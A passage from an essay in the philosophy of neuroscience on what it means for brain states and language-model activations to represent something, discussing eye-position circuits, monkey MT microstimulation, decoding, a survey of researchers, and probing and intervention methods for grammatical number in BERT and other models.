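Shagrir's problem arises for the eye circuit if we change which numbers its firing stands for. Suppose a burst raises the firing by 2, from level 3 to level 5. If each level stands for itself, the circuit has added 3 and 2. If level *n* stands for 2ⁿ, it has multiplied 8 by 4 to get 32. Egan can reply that the angle of the eye increases in step with the level, so addition is the better description of what the circuit does for the eyes. This seems a good reply, and it relies only on causes. But the theory proper then has to mention eye position to explain why the circuit counts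 as an integrator, even if it doesn't have to say that anything represents eye position.

### Dennett and Richmond

Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, rather than from its design or physics. We can apply his test for belief to the eye circuit by asking whether this stance helps us predict what the circuit does. If we treat the circuit as if it knew where the eye should be and tried to keep it there, we can predict that the eye will stay put. But the equation predicts this too, and also how fast the eye will drift. The intentional stance therefore adds little for something as simple as the circuit.

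Egan and Dennett both deny that content depends on a special relation between an inner state and an object. But Dennett's test is about the behaviour of a whole system, which could pass without having a separate inner state for each belief. Egan requires the scientist to identify inner states and say what they do. She says these states have their causal roles whether or not anyone interprets them, so she denies that her view is a version of interpretivism, the position usually associated with Dennett. Dennett thought the patterns that make predictions from the intentional stance succeed are real, so someone who never took that stance would miss something.

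Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, proposes that philosophers ask what the notion of representation does for scientists instead of what representation is. He answers that it lets scientists use the structure of the environment as a model of the brain. Someone who found a computer on a beach would work out what its circuits do by thinking of their voltages as 1s and 0s. Similarly, historians describe the gears of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, in terms of the sun and moon. This lets them use known relations between the sun and moon to model how the gears interact. For the eye circuit, scientists know that position is the integral of velocity. Thinking of one signal as velocity and the other as position suggests that the circuit integrates, which they can then test.

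Richmond points out that his account would make a terrible definition of representation, and he doesn't offer it as one. One person's hippocampus would be an excellent model of another's, but nobody thinks it represents the other's. He compares representation to trees. An ecologist can explain a fall in fish numbers by a loss of trees even if no single property makes something a tree. On his view, calling a response a misrepresentation marks it as a departure from the pattern the scientist mainly wants to explain, which the scientist can then ignore or study. Someone modelling how people read could ignore the eye circuit's leak, while someone studying the feedback would want to include it.

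Richmond agrees with much of what Egan says, but thinks that if she is still trying to say what makes something a representation, she exposes herself to critics who claim that her view must be either a denial that brains represent anything or an unusual form of realism. He avoids this dilemma by not answering the question. He can still believe in the neurons, their activity and the causal models that scientists build, but he doesn't say whether the eye circuit really represents eye position.

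### Can a gloss explain what the eyes do?

If "eye position" is only a gloss, it can't explain why the eyes stay where they are. Egan agrees that "content doesn't causally explain anything". The firing pulls on the muscles because of its strength, and would do so whatever it represented. In *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, Harbecke and Shagrir discuss a common argument of this kind, that content is causally irrelevant because computations aren't sensitive to it. They think this conclusion fits badly with everyday situations.

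Errors seem to give the realist a better case. Suppose that another part of the brain uses a copy of the circuit's signal to work out where things are. Someone's eye muscle is paralysed, so the eye points straight ahead while the signal is the one for 10° to the right. An object straight ahead will seem to be 10° to the right, and the person will reach 10° too far to the right. A natural explanation is that the brain has misrepresented where the eye is. Egan can explain the error without calling it a misrepresentation. The signal normally occurs when the eye is at 10°, the reaching system's calculation works only when the signal and the eye's position match, and this time they don't. Her explanation predicts the same error, so it is hard to see what calling it a misrepresentation adds to the prediction.

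Bechtel objects that Egan's view doesn't fit how neuroscientists work, and argues that research on place cells aims to find out what the cells represent. Egan replies that it aims to find out what the cells respond to and how they affect behaviour, and that once scientists know this, saying that a cell represents a place adds nothing of theoretical importance. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that scientists can't identify the relevant brain states without assigning them content. An experimenter looks for activity that correlates with, for example, a feature of a stimulus, and guesses that the activity represents it. The experimenter may then decide that the timing of the spikes matters more than their rate, or that a population of cells is involved rather than one. Egan, in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, grants that such guesses guide research. But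 she argues that experimenters need only the correlation, which she doesn't count as content. This answers the objection for the eye circuit, because an experimenter can discover that firing rises with the angle of the eye by measuring both.

In the review *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, the philosopher Nico Orlandi (2026) raises a more serious objection to Egan's book. Orlandi points out that even if we can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing or that our interests decide what they represent. The same kind of barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, but what it measures in a particular case depends on how it is connected and used. Egan herself says that a state has cognitive content only if the system uses it in a suitable way.

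In the paralysed person, the signal serves as an instruction to the eye muscles and as a report of the eye's position to the reaching system. The instruction is not carried out, and the report is false. A realist can accept both descriptions and say that the signal's content depends on which part of the brain is using it. Shea could say something similar, since he ties content to the tasks a system performs. Egan has objected, though, that his theory has a pragmatic element he doesn't recognise and leaves content with nothing to explain. She might add that a scientist still has to choose which use of the signal to study. That is true, but the choice determines only which content the scientist talks about, and the reaching system would make the same error either way.

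## Motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys and the step from correlation to use

Both sides of the dispute over the eye-position circuit agree that its signal moves the eyes. Neuroscientists often know less than this about the activity they record. They find that some cells respond to a feature of the world, and then have to work out whether the rest of the brain uses the response. A series of experiments on how monkeys see motion is one of the best-known attempts to find out.

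### Judging the direction of moving dots

The experiments concern the middle temporal area (MT), part of the visual cortex. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) explain in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* that more than 90% of the neurons there are selective for direction. Each fires most when something moves in its preferred direction through its patch of the visual field. Cells with similar preferences lie together in columns.

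In the task, a monkey keeps its gaze on a fixed point while dots flicker in a circular window to one side. Each dot lasts briefly before another replaces it. Some replacements appear a fixed step away, so these dots seem to move together, and the rest appear at random. After a second or two the dots vanish and two lights come on, one for each of two opposite directions. The monkey looks at one of the lights and gets a drink if it chooses correctly. The fewer dots move together, the harder the task. The monkey's threshold is the percentage of dots that have to move together for it to be right 82% of the time.

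Newsome and his colleagues first injected a toxin that destroyed two or three square millimetres of MT. The next day, the monkey's motion thresholds were three to eight times as high as before, but only on the side of the visual field that the damaged tissue served. The monkey could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes as well as before. It recovered within a week of daily practice, though a monkey that lost the whole of MT on one side never fully recovered.

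So MT contributes to judgements of motion, but the damage doesn't show what it contributes. Newsome and colleagues point out that MT might merely supply steady excitation to another area that carries the signals about direction.

### Comparing one neuron with the monkey

To see whether MT's signals were good enough for the task, the experimenters recorded from single neurons there while the monkey performed it. For each neuron, they placed the window over its patch of the visual field and matched the direction and speed of the dots to those that made the neuron respond most strongly.

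They then had to turn spike counts into decisions. They imagined an observer who sees only the responses of this neuron and of an "antineuron", which is identical except that it prefers the opposite direction. The observer chooses the direction preferred by whichever of the two fires more. If N₊ is the neuron's spike count when the dots move in its preferred direction, and N₋ its count when they move the other way, then

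P(correct) = P(N₊ > N₋)

Suppose both counts follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, σ. The observer is then right 82% of the time when the averages differ by about 1.3σ. If σ is 10 spikes, for example, the averages have to be about 13 spikes apart.

One neuron reached this level when 4.4% of the dots moved together, while the monkey needed 6.1% on the same trials. An observer with access to that neuron and its imaginary partner could therefore have done the task slightly better than the monkey. This shows that the neuron's firing carried enough information for the task, but not that the monkey was relying on it.

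*A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* comes closer to showing this by linking a neuron's firing to the monkey's choices as well as to the dots. When a neuron fired more than usual, the monkey was more likely to choose the neuron's preferred direction. The link was modest, but it held across 299 cells. The firing need not have caused the choice, though. Expecting upward motion might have both made the monkey choose "up" more often and raised the activity of cells that prefer upward motion.

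### Adding a current

In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome electrically stimulated MT neurons to test whether the neurons' firing influenced the monkeys' choices. They put an electrode into a cluster of neurons with the same preferred direction. On half of the trials, they passed a current of 10 microamps through it, in 200 pulses a second, for as long as the dots were visible. The current biased the monkeys' choices towards the neurons' preferred direction.

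Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues (1992) report 139 such experiments in *Microstimulation in visual area MT*. The current had a statistically significant effect in 89 of them (64%). In 86 of those, it made the monkey choose the neurons' preferred direction more often.

One can express the size of the effect as a number of dots. Suppose that a monkey without the current chooses "up" half the time when all the dots move at random. With the current, it chooses "up" half the time when 10% of the dots are moving down. The current then has the same effect as making 10% of the dots move up. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

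The monkeys answered by moving their eyes, but the timing of the current suggests that it did not simply cause those movements. It stopped when the dots vanished, which was when the lights came on and the monkey made its choice. *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment* also describes a later version of the task, in which a monkey could report any direction. There, stimulation could shift the reported direction towards the one the stimulated neurons preferred. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, found that the current sped up choices in favour of the preferred direction and slowed down choices against it, as one would expect if the brain treated the extra firing as evidence of motion.

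Recordings alone can't rule out that the brain doesn't use the neurons' signal, or that a third factor, such as expectation, affects both the neurons and the choice. Applying the current addresses both possibilities. The experimenters decided when to apply it, so the monkey's expectations can't explain why its choices differed between trials with and without it. The current's effect also makes it unlikely that MT supplies only a general boost, which would not favour one direction over another.

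The experiments support a conclusion about clusters of cells rather than individual cells, because a current excites many neurons at once. Those neurons excite others in turn, so the behaviour may depend on how the wider network responds, as it may in the experiments that used light on the mouse hippocampus.

### Information, usability and use

The monkey experiments illustrate a scheme that Baker and colleagues proposed for sorting out what researchers mean by "representation". It has three levels.

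| Level | What an inner state needs in order to count as a representation | Evidence from MT |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | It depends statistically on something | Neurons fire more for one direction of motion than for the opposite one |
| 2. Usable | It carries information that is relevant to a task, in a format that some user could read | Comparing two spike counts gives the direction about as accurately as the monkey does |
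| 3. Used | It affects behaviour or further processing | Stimulation shifts the monkey's choices, and damage makes them less accurate |

Baker and colleagues don't regard the higher levels as better. For example, an engineer helping a paralysed person control a robotic arm has to find brain activity that indicates the intended movement in a readable form. It may not matter whether the brain still uses that activity for anything.

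A small example shows how signals can contain information that no simple combination of them reveals, as the retina's output does about objects. Suppose that an object is present when exactly one of two cells fires, and absent when both fire or neither does. Anyone who can see both cells can always tell whether the object is there. Now take a third cell that gives the two inputs weights of *a* and *b*, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold θ. To fire when only one input is active, it needs

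a > θ and b > θ

The third cell must not fire when neither input is active, so θ ≥ 0. Then a + b > 2θ ≥ θ, so the cell also fires when both inputs are active, which is wrong. No choice of weights avoids this.

An intermediate cell that fires only when both inputs do would solve the problem. The third cell could then add the two inputs, subtract twice the intermediate cell's signal, and fire if the result is above ½. The intermediate cell adds no information, because its state follows from the two inputs, but it makes the information easier to use. Similarly, later visual areas can't contain more information about an object than the retina's output does, but they can put that information into a form that other parts of the brain can use.

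Whether information is usable depends on the user. Baker and colleagues compare the retina's output to an encrypted file, which someone with the key can read. A person's own visual system has the key, so one could say the retina represents objects for that person, but not for a scientist with a simpler decoder.

At Level 3, a state misrepresents if its effect would have been appropriate had the situation been different. If the dots are moving down and the current makes the monkey report "up", the stimulated neurons have affected the choice as upward motion would have, so it is natural to say that they misrepresented the motion.

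But showing that a signal is used doesn't determine exactly what it represents. The monkeys had to keep their eyes still, so the dots' direction of motion on the screen always matched their image's direction of motion on the retina. The current would have had the same effect whether the neurons represented motion on the screen or motion on the retina. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about the frog, where decades of evidence that a signal guides the tongue have not settled whether the signal represents food.

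Level 3 also leaves out states that don't affect behaviour yet. Someone might memorise the sound of a foreign phrase years before learning what it means. The memory does very little at first and becomes useful as the person learns the language, but a psychologist who studies learning would want to be able to talk about it from the start.

### Why people in prism glasses reach the wrong way

The prism glasses mentioned earlier flip the image from left to right and make a person reach to the wrong side. They do not reduce the information in the visual system, so nothing has gone wrong at Level 1. Baker and colleagues suggest that the error may be a case of misuse. The information is relevant and in a usable format, but the rest of the brain responds to each pattern of visual activity as it did before the person put the glasses on.

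People who keep such glasses on can learn to reach correctly. The pattern that used to send the hand left now sends it right. If use determines content, the pattern's meaning seems to have changed from *object on the left* to *object on the right*. One could instead say that the pattern still means *left*, and is still wrong, but that the system controlling the hand has learned to correct for it. This would fit Neander's view, which ties content to what the visual system evolved to respond to. Both descriptions predict the same movements, so we can't decide between them by watching the person reach.

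### What decoding shows

Researchers can rarely stimulate people's neurons with electric current, as they did in monkey MT. They more often record brain activity, usually with a scanner, and train a computer program called a decoder to predict from it what the person is seeing or doing. (Probes for artificial networks work in much the same way.) When the decoder succeeds, researchers often conclude that the recorded brain area represents whatever the decoder predicted.

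The philosophers J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein call this inference the "decoder's dictum", and argue that it is mistaken. The experimenter's decoder will use any difference in the recordings that improves its predictions, whether or not anything in the brain is sensitive to that difference. Its success therefore shows that the information is available to someone with the recordings, but not that the brain uses it. The imaginary observer in the MT experiments is a very simple decoder, so its success alone did not show that the brain used the information. The evidence for that came when the experimenters applied the current.

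A later experiment on MT suggests that neurons can carry information that an animal makes little use of. Many MT neurons respond to depth as well as direction, detecting depth from small differences between the images in the two eyes. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* describes stimulation at 102 sites in three monkeys, which again had to judge only direction. In two of the monkeys, the current had a large effect on these judgments at sites where the neurons were not selective for depth, but little or none where they were. Differences in how well the neurons distinguished directions did not explain this. A decoder could have read the direction of motion from either kind of site, but these two monkeys seem to have relied mostly on the sites that were not selective for depth.

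One reply from defenders of decoding is to use only decoders that the brain could plausibly implement. Most studies use linear decoders, which add up their inputs with different weights, much as a neuron is often supposed to do. Baker and colleagues note that a linear decoder may miss information that the brain can read, because single neurons can do more than add. It may also find information that a neuron could not read, because it can combine every recording it is given, whereas a neuron receives signals from relatively few others. And even if a neuron *could* read the information, there might not be one that does.

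Another reply is that an animal's brain probably uses information that is easy to read and relevant to what the animal is doing. This is a sensible working assumption, but the depth-selective sites in MT appear to be an exception.

A better reply is to connect the decoder's output with behaviour. If a decoder is less reliable at classifying some pictures from someone's brain activity, and the person is also slower to classify those pictures, the brain is more likely to be using the activity that the decoder uses. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein favour this approach themselves. The evidence is still correlational, like the link between the firing of MT neurons and the monkeys' choices, but it excludes many signals that the brain doesn't use.

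Decoding can also cast serious doubt on the hypothesis that a region holds some information in a simple format, if no simple decoder can find that information in good recordings. Failure to find it with a brain scanner is weaker evidence, because the relevant activity may be too brief or too localised for the scanner to detect.

### Do neuroscientists observe representations?

In 2018 Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini argued that neural representations are as real as neurons, because neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate them in the laboratory. They thought philosophers were wrong to treat representations as theoretical posits, whose existence we have to infer. MT looks like a good example of what they had in mind. Experimenters record a signal about motion, then insert one of their own, and the monkey acts as though it had seen something different.

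One objection is that the experimenters observe only that the neurons fire, that the firing depends on the dots, and that it affects the choice. Ramsey could accept all of this and still ask why the neurons are not just a relay between the motion and the eye movement. Egan could also accept it and say that describing the neurons as representing motion is a gloss on these facts.

Thomson and Piccinini could answer that observing anything scientifically important takes some theory, since a biologist who sees that a structure is a pump also has to know what pumps are. But biologists agree about what pumps are, while the dispute about MT is partly over what representations are. If Baker and colleagues' Level 3 is the standard, the experiments do show representations in MT, and they do so through observation and intervention, not philosophical argument. The experiments can't show that Ramsey should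 accept that standard.

### A survey of researchers

If neuroscientists already shared a clear standard, philosophers could adopt it. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tried to find out whether they do. They gave researchers short descriptions of experiments and asked how they would describe the results, rather than asking for definitions. They sent 14,338 emails, many of which never got past university servers, and also advertised online. The survey was completed by 736 people, and Favela and Machery analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

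The experiments in the survey were about brain activity that occurs when people look at faces. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the activity represents faces, is about them, identifies them, carries information about them, responds to them or processes them. There were four studies:

- In the first, some participants read about a single neuron and others about a whole brain area. This made very little difference to their answers.
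- In the second, the area responded either only to faces or to houses as well. Psychologists were more willing to say that it represented faces if it responded only to them. The effect on neuroscientists was smaller and not statistically significant.
- In the third, some participants learned that the area was part of a larger network for recognising faces. There was no sign that this made them more willing to call its activity a representation.
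- In the fourth, an area that responds to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists were on the whole unwilling to say that it had misrepresented the house.

Participants readily said that the brain responds to faces, processes them and carries information about them. When asked whether it represents them, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". The answers clustered around the middle, so the average did not come from an even split between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Yet when asked whether cognition involves representations, a very large majority in each discipline said yes.

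Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is probably imprecise and that scientists should either reform it or stop using it, but they don't say which. In their *Precis* of the paper, they call the concept "unclear", because researchers are unsure when to apply it, and "confused", because researchers don't distinguish representations from natural signs, such as smoke, which can't be wrong. They doubt that either reform or elimination would succeed, and suggest a third option, living with the imprecision, as biologists have done with "gene".

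However, the participants may have had good reason to hesitate. Most of the descriptions reported only that some activity occurred when people looked at faces, which is Level 1 evidence. Someone who thinks a representation has to be used could not decide from that evidence whether to agree. The third study mentioned a larger network, but no experiment in which changing the area's activity changed what people recognised. It would be useful to know how the same researchers would have described the MT experiments. In an informal poll that Baker and colleagues ran at a conference in 2024, some researchers said they think about representations at a higher level than the one at which they publish, and none said the reverse. This fits the suggestion that researchers can have a demanding idea of representation but lack the evidence to apply it.

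The reluctance to attribute misrepresentation may have a similar explanation. A reader of the precis suggested that scientists might want to know much more about what a brain area does before saying it has made a mistake. According to the reply, the data can't rule this out, but the area in question is well known for its role in processing faces.

Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the survey, accepts its results but not its conclusion. He argues that a concept can be useful to scientists without sorting things into those that fall under it and those that don't. Engineers use fluid mechanics to model traffic, for example, and asking them whether traffic is a fluid would not reveal why fluid mechanics helps. He thinks experimenters should instead study what scientists can predict or explain by describing something as a representation.

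Ben Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, would rather reform the concept of representation than abandon it. He observes that the third study described what the brain area contributes to a network, not what evolution or learning had selected it to do. Many philosophers think that only selected functions make error possible, so he proposes further studies that vary how old and how widespread the network is. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, regard the ambiguity as a sign that the science is still in progress, not as a defect.

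Favela and Machery have since moved in this direction. In a follow-up paper, which they discussed with Egan and others on a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), they argue that it may be acceptable for researchers to use the word "representation" in different ways. That seems reasonable as long as nobody concludes that the brain uses information just because neurons carry it. An essay in The Transmitter recommends the more cautious policy of agreeing on more specific terms, so that researchers can say whether they mean a simple correlation or something more like an inner model.

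## Testing whether a language model represents grammar

Suppose that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A natural explanation is that it misidentified "waltzes" as a verb, as in "she waltzes", which would give the sentence one verb too many. The mistake could have other causes, though, and the output alone doesn't show which one is responsible. Harding (2023) uses this example in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* to ask what would make the explanation testable.

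Neuroscientists who study MT in monkeys can excite a cluster of cells with a current, but can't control exactly which cells respond. With a language model, researchers can read every activation, set any of them to a new value and run the same sentence again. But it is still hard to change what an activation represents about one thing without changing anything else.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding divides a model in two at some layer. The encoder turns a sentence s into an activation h(s), and the decoder turns h(s) into an output. A task D consists of a set of sentences and a measure of how good each output is. A property Z, such as the part of speech of a certain word, has a set of possible labels, and each sentence has a true one. Harding proposes three criteria for saying that the activations represent Z:

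1. Information: the activations carry information about Z.
2. Use: the model uses that information to perform D.
3. Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent Z.

She aims to connect each criterion with an experiment. She doesn't offer them as a complete theory of representation, because they do little to settle exactly which property the activations represent.

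The experiment for information uses a probe. A researcher runs the model on sentences whose labels are known, trains the probe to predict the label from h(s), and then tries it on new sentences. If the probe gives the true label a probability of p, its loss on that sentence is −log₂ p. The average loss L can't be lower, in the long run, than the uncertainty about Z that remains once one knows h, so

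I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − L

For example, if half the words are nouns and half are verbs, the entropy of the label, H(Z), is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the true label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.15 bits, so the activations carry at least about 0.85 bits of information about whether the word is a noun or a verb. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a better probe might have succeeded.

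### Removing and correcting a label

To test for use, a researcher changes h(s) so that it carries less information about Z, and sees whether the output gets worse. The decoder has no separate part that reads off "noun" or "verb", so it isn't obvious what would count as less information for the decoder. Harding's solution is to let probes stand in for it. They have to be probes that the decoder could plausibly resemble, so if the decoder is linear, for instance, the probes should be too. Changing h to h′ removes information about Z if every successful probe g of this kind becomes less certain:

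H(g(h′)) > H(g(h))

The change must also leave other information alone. For every other property Y, the probes for Y should give almost the same probabilities as before:

D(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(h′)) ≈ 0

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart.

Harding illustrates the need for this second condition with the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", where BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose a researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT no longer prefers either verb. This suggests that BERT was using that information, but if removing it also scrambled the information about how the words fit together, that could explain the result equally well.

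Because nobody can train a probe for every other property, Harding suggests checking many of them and comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size. Whether activations represent something then becomes a matter of degree, which she considers an advantage. If no intervention can separate two properties, she thinks it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

The test for misrepresentation is similar, except that the researcher now moves the activation towards the true label. If p is the true label, written as a set of probabilities, every plausible probe has to end up closer to it:

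D(p ‖ g(h′)) < D(p ‖ g(h))

The predictions of the probes for other properties should again stay the same. According to Harding, h(s) misrepresents Z if and only if this correction improves the output. In her example, the researcher changes the activation until the probes predict that "waltzes" is a noun. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the activation had misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. If the judgement doesn't improve, the explanation fails for that layer.

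### A two-number example

An invented model whose activation is just two numbers, x and y, shows how the tests work. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. One probe computes the probability that "waltzes" is a noun as σ(2x), and another computes the probability that "danced" is a verb as σ(2y). The decoder computes the probability that the sentence is grammatical as σ(2x + y).

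| Sentence and intervention | (x, y) | "Waltzes" is a noun | Sentence is grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John danced three waltzes" | (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| The same, with the label removed | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| "John danced waltzes across the room" | (−1, 1) | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| The same, with the label corrected | (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Removing the label makes a good judgement worse, so the model uses the label. Correcting the label fixes the bad judgement, so the activation misrepresented "waltzes". Neither intervention changes y, so the probe for "danced" gives the same output throughout.

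Suppose the probe for "danced" gives σ(x + y) instead. Removing the label for "waltzes" by setting x to 0 lowers this probe's probability from 0.88 to 0.73, which breaks the second condition. The researcher can avoid this by raising y to 2 at the same time. The probability that the sentence is grammatical then falls only to 0.88 instead of 0.73, so about two thirds of the original effect came from disturbing the information about "danced".

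The example also shows a problem with applying the use test to one sentence at a time, as Harding's definition does. If we remove the label from the sentence that the model gets wrong, x goes from −1 to 0 and the judgement improves from 0.27 to 0.73. By that definition, the model wasn't using the information on that sentence, even though using it caused the mistake. The test can show use only on sentences that the model gets right.

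### Experiments on grammatical number

Experimenters have most often applied such interventions to subject-verb agreement, because English offers a clear right answer ("the key is" but "the keys are"). In 2018 Mario Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues used a probe's errors to adjust a model's activations, which Harding now describes as an approximation to the correction test. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that this made the model more accurate at agreement. Later experimenters erased grammatical number from BERT's activations at different layers, and found that BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs. Hao (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, traced where BERT encodes the subject's number. At the first layer it is in the activation for the subject. In the middle layers it spreads across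 the activations for several words, especially if the sentence gives more than one clue to the number, and by the last layer it is in the activation for the verb.

In more recent work on larger models, *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) studied six models ranging from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to Qwen2.5, with 32 billion. The newest date from 2024, so all six are well behind the strongest models now in use. Schiffman looked for directions along which a layer's activations vary widely and along which changes affect the model's choice of verb. Each model had a single direction that stood out in a late layer.

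Let q be a vector of length 1 in this direction, and h the activation for the last word before the verb, measured from the average activation. The activation's position along the direction is z = q·h, and Schiffman's interventions were:

- keep only this direction, replacing h with zq
- remove it, replacing h with h − zq
- flip it, replacing h with h − 2zq

The score was the probability that a model leans more towards a plural verb after a plural subject than after a singular one, so guessing would give 0.5. Keeping only the one direction gave a score of at least 0.91 in every model. Removing that direction gave at most 0.25, and flipping it gave at most 0.10. In one case, flipping it after "The key next to the cabinets" cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman applied the intervention continuously as the models wrote, they produced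 phrases such as "artificial intelligence have already made great strides".

A score of 0.25 after removal is strange, because deleting only the subject's number should have left the models choosing at chance. They favoured the wrong verb, so their choices still depended on the subject's number in some way. They may have relied on another cue, such as the number of a nearer noun like "cabinets".

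It is also unclear whether the direction encodes grammatical number in general or is an instruction to produce a plural verb. Schiffman takes it to encode number, because flipping it affected many verbs other than the four used to find it. But this layer is close to the output, and flipping such an instruction would have affected those verbs too. The same question of whether a signal is information or a command came up with the eye-position circuit.

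Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, come closer to separating the two by intervening on the subject itself. For Pythia-70m, a small research model, they trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite each activation as a short list of active "features" from a much longer list. They found features for plural nouns, plural subjects and producing a plural verb. Removing the plural features from a noun such as "men" made the model continue with singular verbs, and adding them to a singular noun made it continue with plural verbs. Because they made the change several steps before the verb, it is natural to describe it as a change to the noun's encoded number. They report similar results for two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

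Features for singular nouns had less effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that Pythia-70m marks plurals and treats a noun without the mark as singular. A probe could easily miss this, because it can predict "singular" equally well from a singular mark or from the absence of a plural one.

### Labels a probe can memorise

A probe can succeed because of what it learned in training rather than because of how the model organises its activations. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control task to check for this. The researcher gives each word a fixed, arbitrary label, so "waltzes" might always be type 1 and "danced" type 2. The labels are unrelated to the language, so a probe can do well only by memorising them. If it can do this, its success at predicting nouns and verbs might also come from memorising words. Harding would not use such a probe in place of the decoder, because she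 assumes that the decoder doesn't work by memorising the labels of individual words.

### Information without use, and effects without a normal role

Passing the control task doesn't show that the model uses the information. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that altering some of the features Pythia-70m activates on plural nouns has no effect on the verb. A probe could predict the noun's number from those features too.

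Solinsky and Pakhomov also found the opposite problem, that a feature can strongly affect behaviour when an experimenter sets it even though the model doesn't normally use it that way. In sentences such as "The dogs that the woman sees", switching on one feature at the last word made plural verbs much more likely. Without that intervention, the feature followed the number of "woman", not "dogs", so the model doesn't use it to match the main verb with its subject. They therefore also check whether a feature takes clearly different values for singular and plural subjects when nobody intervenes.

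A removal test can also fail because the model has the information in more than one place. Schiffman gave the same six models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Flipping a small part of the activation at the last word made all six models prefer the wrong name, but removing that part had little effect, leaving the score at 0.80 or higher. The models came close to guessing only when Schiffman removed parts of the activations at both the last word and the repeated name. Someone who removed only the part at the last word could have concluded that the models didn't use the information there.

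### Activations that never normally occur

In the two-number example, perhaps every noun gives x = 1 and every verb gives x = −1. Setting x to 0 then creates an activation that no sentence produces. The invented decoder still gives sensible output, but a real one might not, so worse output would not show that the model had been using the label.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed grammatical properties from BERT's activations and measured how well BERT still predicted words. To remove a property, it trained a linear probe to detect that property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until they failed. Removing part of speech hurt the prediction of conjunctions and determiners more than that of nouns and verbs, and BERT often predicted a content word where a function word belonged.

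*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared this method with two that make smaller changes. Mean projection removes the direction that separates the average activations for different labels. LEACE removes the information that linear probes can detect while otherwise changing the activations as little as possible. Before these interventions, BERT predicted the right word 57% of the time. The table shows its accuracy after them in two sets of results, with random directions removed as a control.

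| Method | Accuracy after removing the property | Accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 17% and 14% | 9% and 5% |
| Mean projection | 45% and 34% | 57% and 57% |
| LEACE | 48% and 38% | 57% and 57% |

With the older method, removing random directions harmed BERT's predictions even more than removing the property did. The fall from 57% to 17% is therefore not good evidence that BERT uses the property, because deleting so much of the activation would have ruined its predictions anyway. With the newer methods, removing random directions made almost no difference, so the smaller falls from removing the property are better evidence that BERT uses it.

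Schiffman acknowledges that passing the tests for keeping and removing a direction doesn't show that the changed activations are normal. A correction may be safer than a removal in this respect, because it can move the activation to where the activations for real nouns already are. Researchers can also copy in an activation from another sentence, as they do when testing for causal abstraction. Harding objects that this assumes the copied activation represents its own sentence correctly. We can't assume that when we are trying to find out why the model made a mistake.

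### Features in untrained networks

A sparse autoencoder will also find features in a network with random weights. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so certain words will reliably activate certain features, and some of these features may look meaningful to someone reading the examples. Solinsky and Pakhomov call such features meaningless because there is no useful pattern in how they affect the words the network produces.

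Similarities between networks can mislead in the same way. Schiffman trained small networks on sequences of four symbols and compared the three most important directions in each network with those in the others. The first two matched closely even in untrained networks, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.79. Only the third had a clearly higher correlation in trained networks, at 0.95 compared with 0.45 in untrained ones.

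Harding's use criterion rightly excludes this case. A probe might succeed on an untrained network, but the network already can't choose the right verb, so removing a label can't make its choices worse.

### Yetman's four conditions

The philosopher Cameron Yetman, in *Representation in large language models*, gives a more general account. On his account, an inner state R of a system represents a feature z of its input or environment if

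1. R carries information about z (information),
2. the system can exploit that information (exploitability),
3. exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z (behaviour), and
4. R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces that behaviour (role).

Yetman claims that these conditions are sufficient, not that they are necessary. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. He would test the first two conditions with probes and the other two with interventions. If a simple probe can extract the information, that is good evidence that the rest of the network could exploit it, just as an adult can presumably follow the clues in a scavenger hunt if a child can.

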